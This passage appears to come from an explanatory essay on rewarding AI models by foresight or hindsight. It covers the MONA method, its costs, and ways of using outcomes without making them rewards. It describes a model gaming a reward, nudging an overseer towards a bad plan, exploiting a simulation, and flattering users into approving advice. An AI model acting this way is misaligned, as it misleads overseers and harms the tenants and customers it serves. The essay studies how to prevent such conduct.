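| Whether the overseer expects the step to help | The overseer may be mistaken or misled |
| A forecast by experts or a prediction market | They may foresee a high score without objecting to how the model gets it |
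| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | The model may nudge the overseer towards a bad plan |
| A simulation in which the model finishes the task | The model can exploit anything that the simulation includes |
| What really happened | The same as with ordinary training |

The third row shows a risk of using a forecasting model to judge housing advice. The model might correctly predict that an answer will keep the tenant out of court, but fail to predict that this will happen because the tenant moves out.

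MONA can reduce a model's performance. In a 2016 Go match, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say a model trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. MONA also needs fairly reliable approval. In their simple simulated world, the less reliable the approval was, the more steps ahead the model had to optimise to do the task well, and looking further ahead made reward hacking more likely. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

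### Combining foresight and hindsight

Supporters of hindsight feedback can reply, with good reason, that the problem began with approval in advance. People who compared plans on Planorama chose little better than chance, and users rate flattering advice highly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't fix sycophancy, because a flattering answer can win approval in a single step. An overseer who prefers the brisk letter to the landlord will keep approving it.

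Simulation can answer part of the safety objection. In the loan experiment, the hidden information reached the decision-maker through the summary. In the method of Liang and colleagues, the model that predicts the result is not shown the conversation. But a simulated customer still reads the chatbot's answer and acts on it, so a chatbot could learn to steer customers towards whatever scores well, such as the needlessly expensive dishwasher.

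A company could also use outcomes to educate the overseer without using them to score individual answers. A housing lawyer who has read a thousand eviction records can judge the brisk letter without knowing what happened to this tenant. The assistant then gains nothing by influencing this tenant's record, at least until the lawyer starts reading the records of tenants whom earlier versions of the assistant advised.

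When a company knows the result, it can hide it from the people who judge the reasoning. Oeberst and Goeckenjan similarly suggest giving expert witnesses in medical negligence cases only the information the doctor had at the time. One group of raters could judge the answer to the tenant based on what the assistant knew, while another recorded what happened. If a well-reasoned answer ended in eviction, the company could find out whether the tenant was unlucky or the assistant had missed a question it should have asked. If a poor answer ended well, the company could withhold the reward and check whether the assistant had gamed the measure. This takes two sets of judgments, but the tutoring experiment by Macina and colleagues suggests that it can be worth the expense.

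The MONA experiments also suggest a way to use outcomes without making them rewards. The thorough tests exposed the bad programs because the model had never trained on those tests. A company could similarly follow up a random sample of tenants and use the results only to check whether its reward model still gives higher scores to advice that works. The check would become less useful if the company kept releasing whichever version scored best on it, because it would gradually become another reward.
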